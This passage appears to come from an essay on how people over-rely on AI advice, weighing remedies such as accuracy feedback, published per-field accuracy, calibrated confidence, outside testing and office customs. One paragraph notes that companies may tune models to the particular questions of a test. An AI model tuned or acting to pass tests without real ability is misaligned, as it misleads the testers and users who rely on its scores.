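Prompt feedback has the best experimental support of any remedy, since it made students follow an accurate AI much more than an inaccurate one. It raises the standing of a good AI and lowers that of a bad one. But for many questions, nobody can reveal the correct answer promptly, and people may correct their beliefs too slowly even with feedback.

An employer could work around the first problem by mixing questions with known answers into its staff's work and showing them the results immediately. On 20 such questions, an AI with 95% accuracy would typically get 19 right, while one with 55% accuracy would typically get 11.

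AI companies have mixed incentives to provide feedback on their products' answers. The company with the most accurate product could win customers by doing so, but checking answers costs money, and every product would lose some trust when users learned of mistakes they would otherwise have missed. Employers have a stronger incentive because they pay for those mistakes.

Publishing an AI's accuracy in each field would help people who can't check answers themselves. *Human prestige psychology can promote adaptive inequality in social influence* offers indirect support, since participants relied much less on prestige when they had results from ten rounds. Participants in Brand and colleagues' quiz also strongly preferred information about the topic at hand, though both experiments used human demonstrators.

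The figures would have to come from enough questions. If an AI is right with probability p, the typical error in its measured accuracy after n questions is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

If an AI is right 90% of the time, its measured accuracy has a standard error of 3 percentage points after 100 questions and about 1 point after 1,000. A test of 100 questions therefore can't reliably distinguish 90% accuracy from 85%. Users would also need to know how often people like them are right, and testers would have to repeat the test whenever a company replaced the model.

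Publishing an AI's accuracy by field would raise its standing where it does well and lower it where it does badly. This gives companies a reason to publish the good results and withhold the bad ones. The figures could also make shared mistakes more common. If everyone chose the most accurate chatbot in each field, much as participants in the prestige experiment converged on the best performer, they would all share its remaining mistakes.

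### Making doubt useful

An AI's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A calibrated AI could reduce shared mistakes because people would know when to think for themselves.

Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall and marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful. It is right on 60% of those and on 97.5% of the rest. A user who would be right 70% of the time on every kind of question could follow the confident answers and ignore the doubtful ones. The user would then be right

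0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 70% = 92%

of the time, only two points better than by always deferring. The 101 advisers would gain much more. If they judged the doubtful questions independently, their majority would almost always be right on those, and the AI would mislead them all on only 2% of questions instead of 10%.

Fregosi and colleagues found that people respond to an AI's confidence even when it is misplaced, so adding doubt to every answer would lower an AI's standing without helping anyone. The AI has to express doubt mainly about answers that are likely to be wrong.

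Companies may worry that an AI that admits ignorance will look less capable than a competitor that always answers. Tests that penalise wrong answers give companies a reason to build AIs that admit ignorance anyway. Leading models differ in how often they guess, which shows that developers can make models that guess much less, though a model that refuses too many questions is not very useful. A user who learned over time that an AI's confident answers were nearly always right would have good reason to trust those answers more.

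### Outside testers

Independent testing applies Goldman's third test, which is to consider how people who assess experts judge them. It can reveal weaknesses that a chatbot's users would probably miss, such as Claude's poor answers about voting. It also gives the public a better second-order cue than popularity does, because testers, unlike most users, have compared the AI's answers with the right ones.

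It is less clear that people would take notice, since popularity swayed participants in Alexander and colleagues' maze experiment more than accuracy did. Levy's objection also applies, because users have to decide which testers to trust. But institutions can make some of these decisions for them. A hospital that employs people who understand the tests can approve a system for reading one kind of scan, so that patients don't have to evaluate it themselves.

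Testing raises the standing of AI systems that do well and lowers that of the others, so companies with weak products have little reason to take part unless customers or governments insist. Companies that do take part have reason to prepare their models for the particular questions in the test. Testers can make this harder by choosing the fields themselves and keeping new questions secret until the test.

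### Customs that hold prestige down

Some societies limit prestige directly. The Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari insult a good hunter's meat, which keeps his standing in check while still letting others benefit from his skill.

In Morgan and colleagues' formula, such a custom might work by lowering prestige sensitivity, so that a hunter's lead over others would add less to his influence. But their paper reports that social influence is unequal even in relatively egalitarian populations, so customs like this probably reduce differences in influence without removing them.

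Nobody seems to have tested a similar custom for AI. An office could begin its weekly meeting by reading out the assistant's worst mistake, or ask one person to argue against its answer before the group decides. It could also hide how many colleagues use each assistant, and have staff write down their own answers before they see the AI's. Writing answers down first would do the most to keep people's mistakes independent, though it would take up some of the time the AI saves.

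These customs would mostly lower an AI's standing, whether or not it deserved that standing. Mocking an AI that is right 99% of the time could lead people to ignore good advice, especially if the mistake everyone hears about is blatant. An office could reduce this risk by reporting how many answers were correct along with the mistake. AI companies have little reason to encourage these customs, but users and employers can adopt them without the companies' help.
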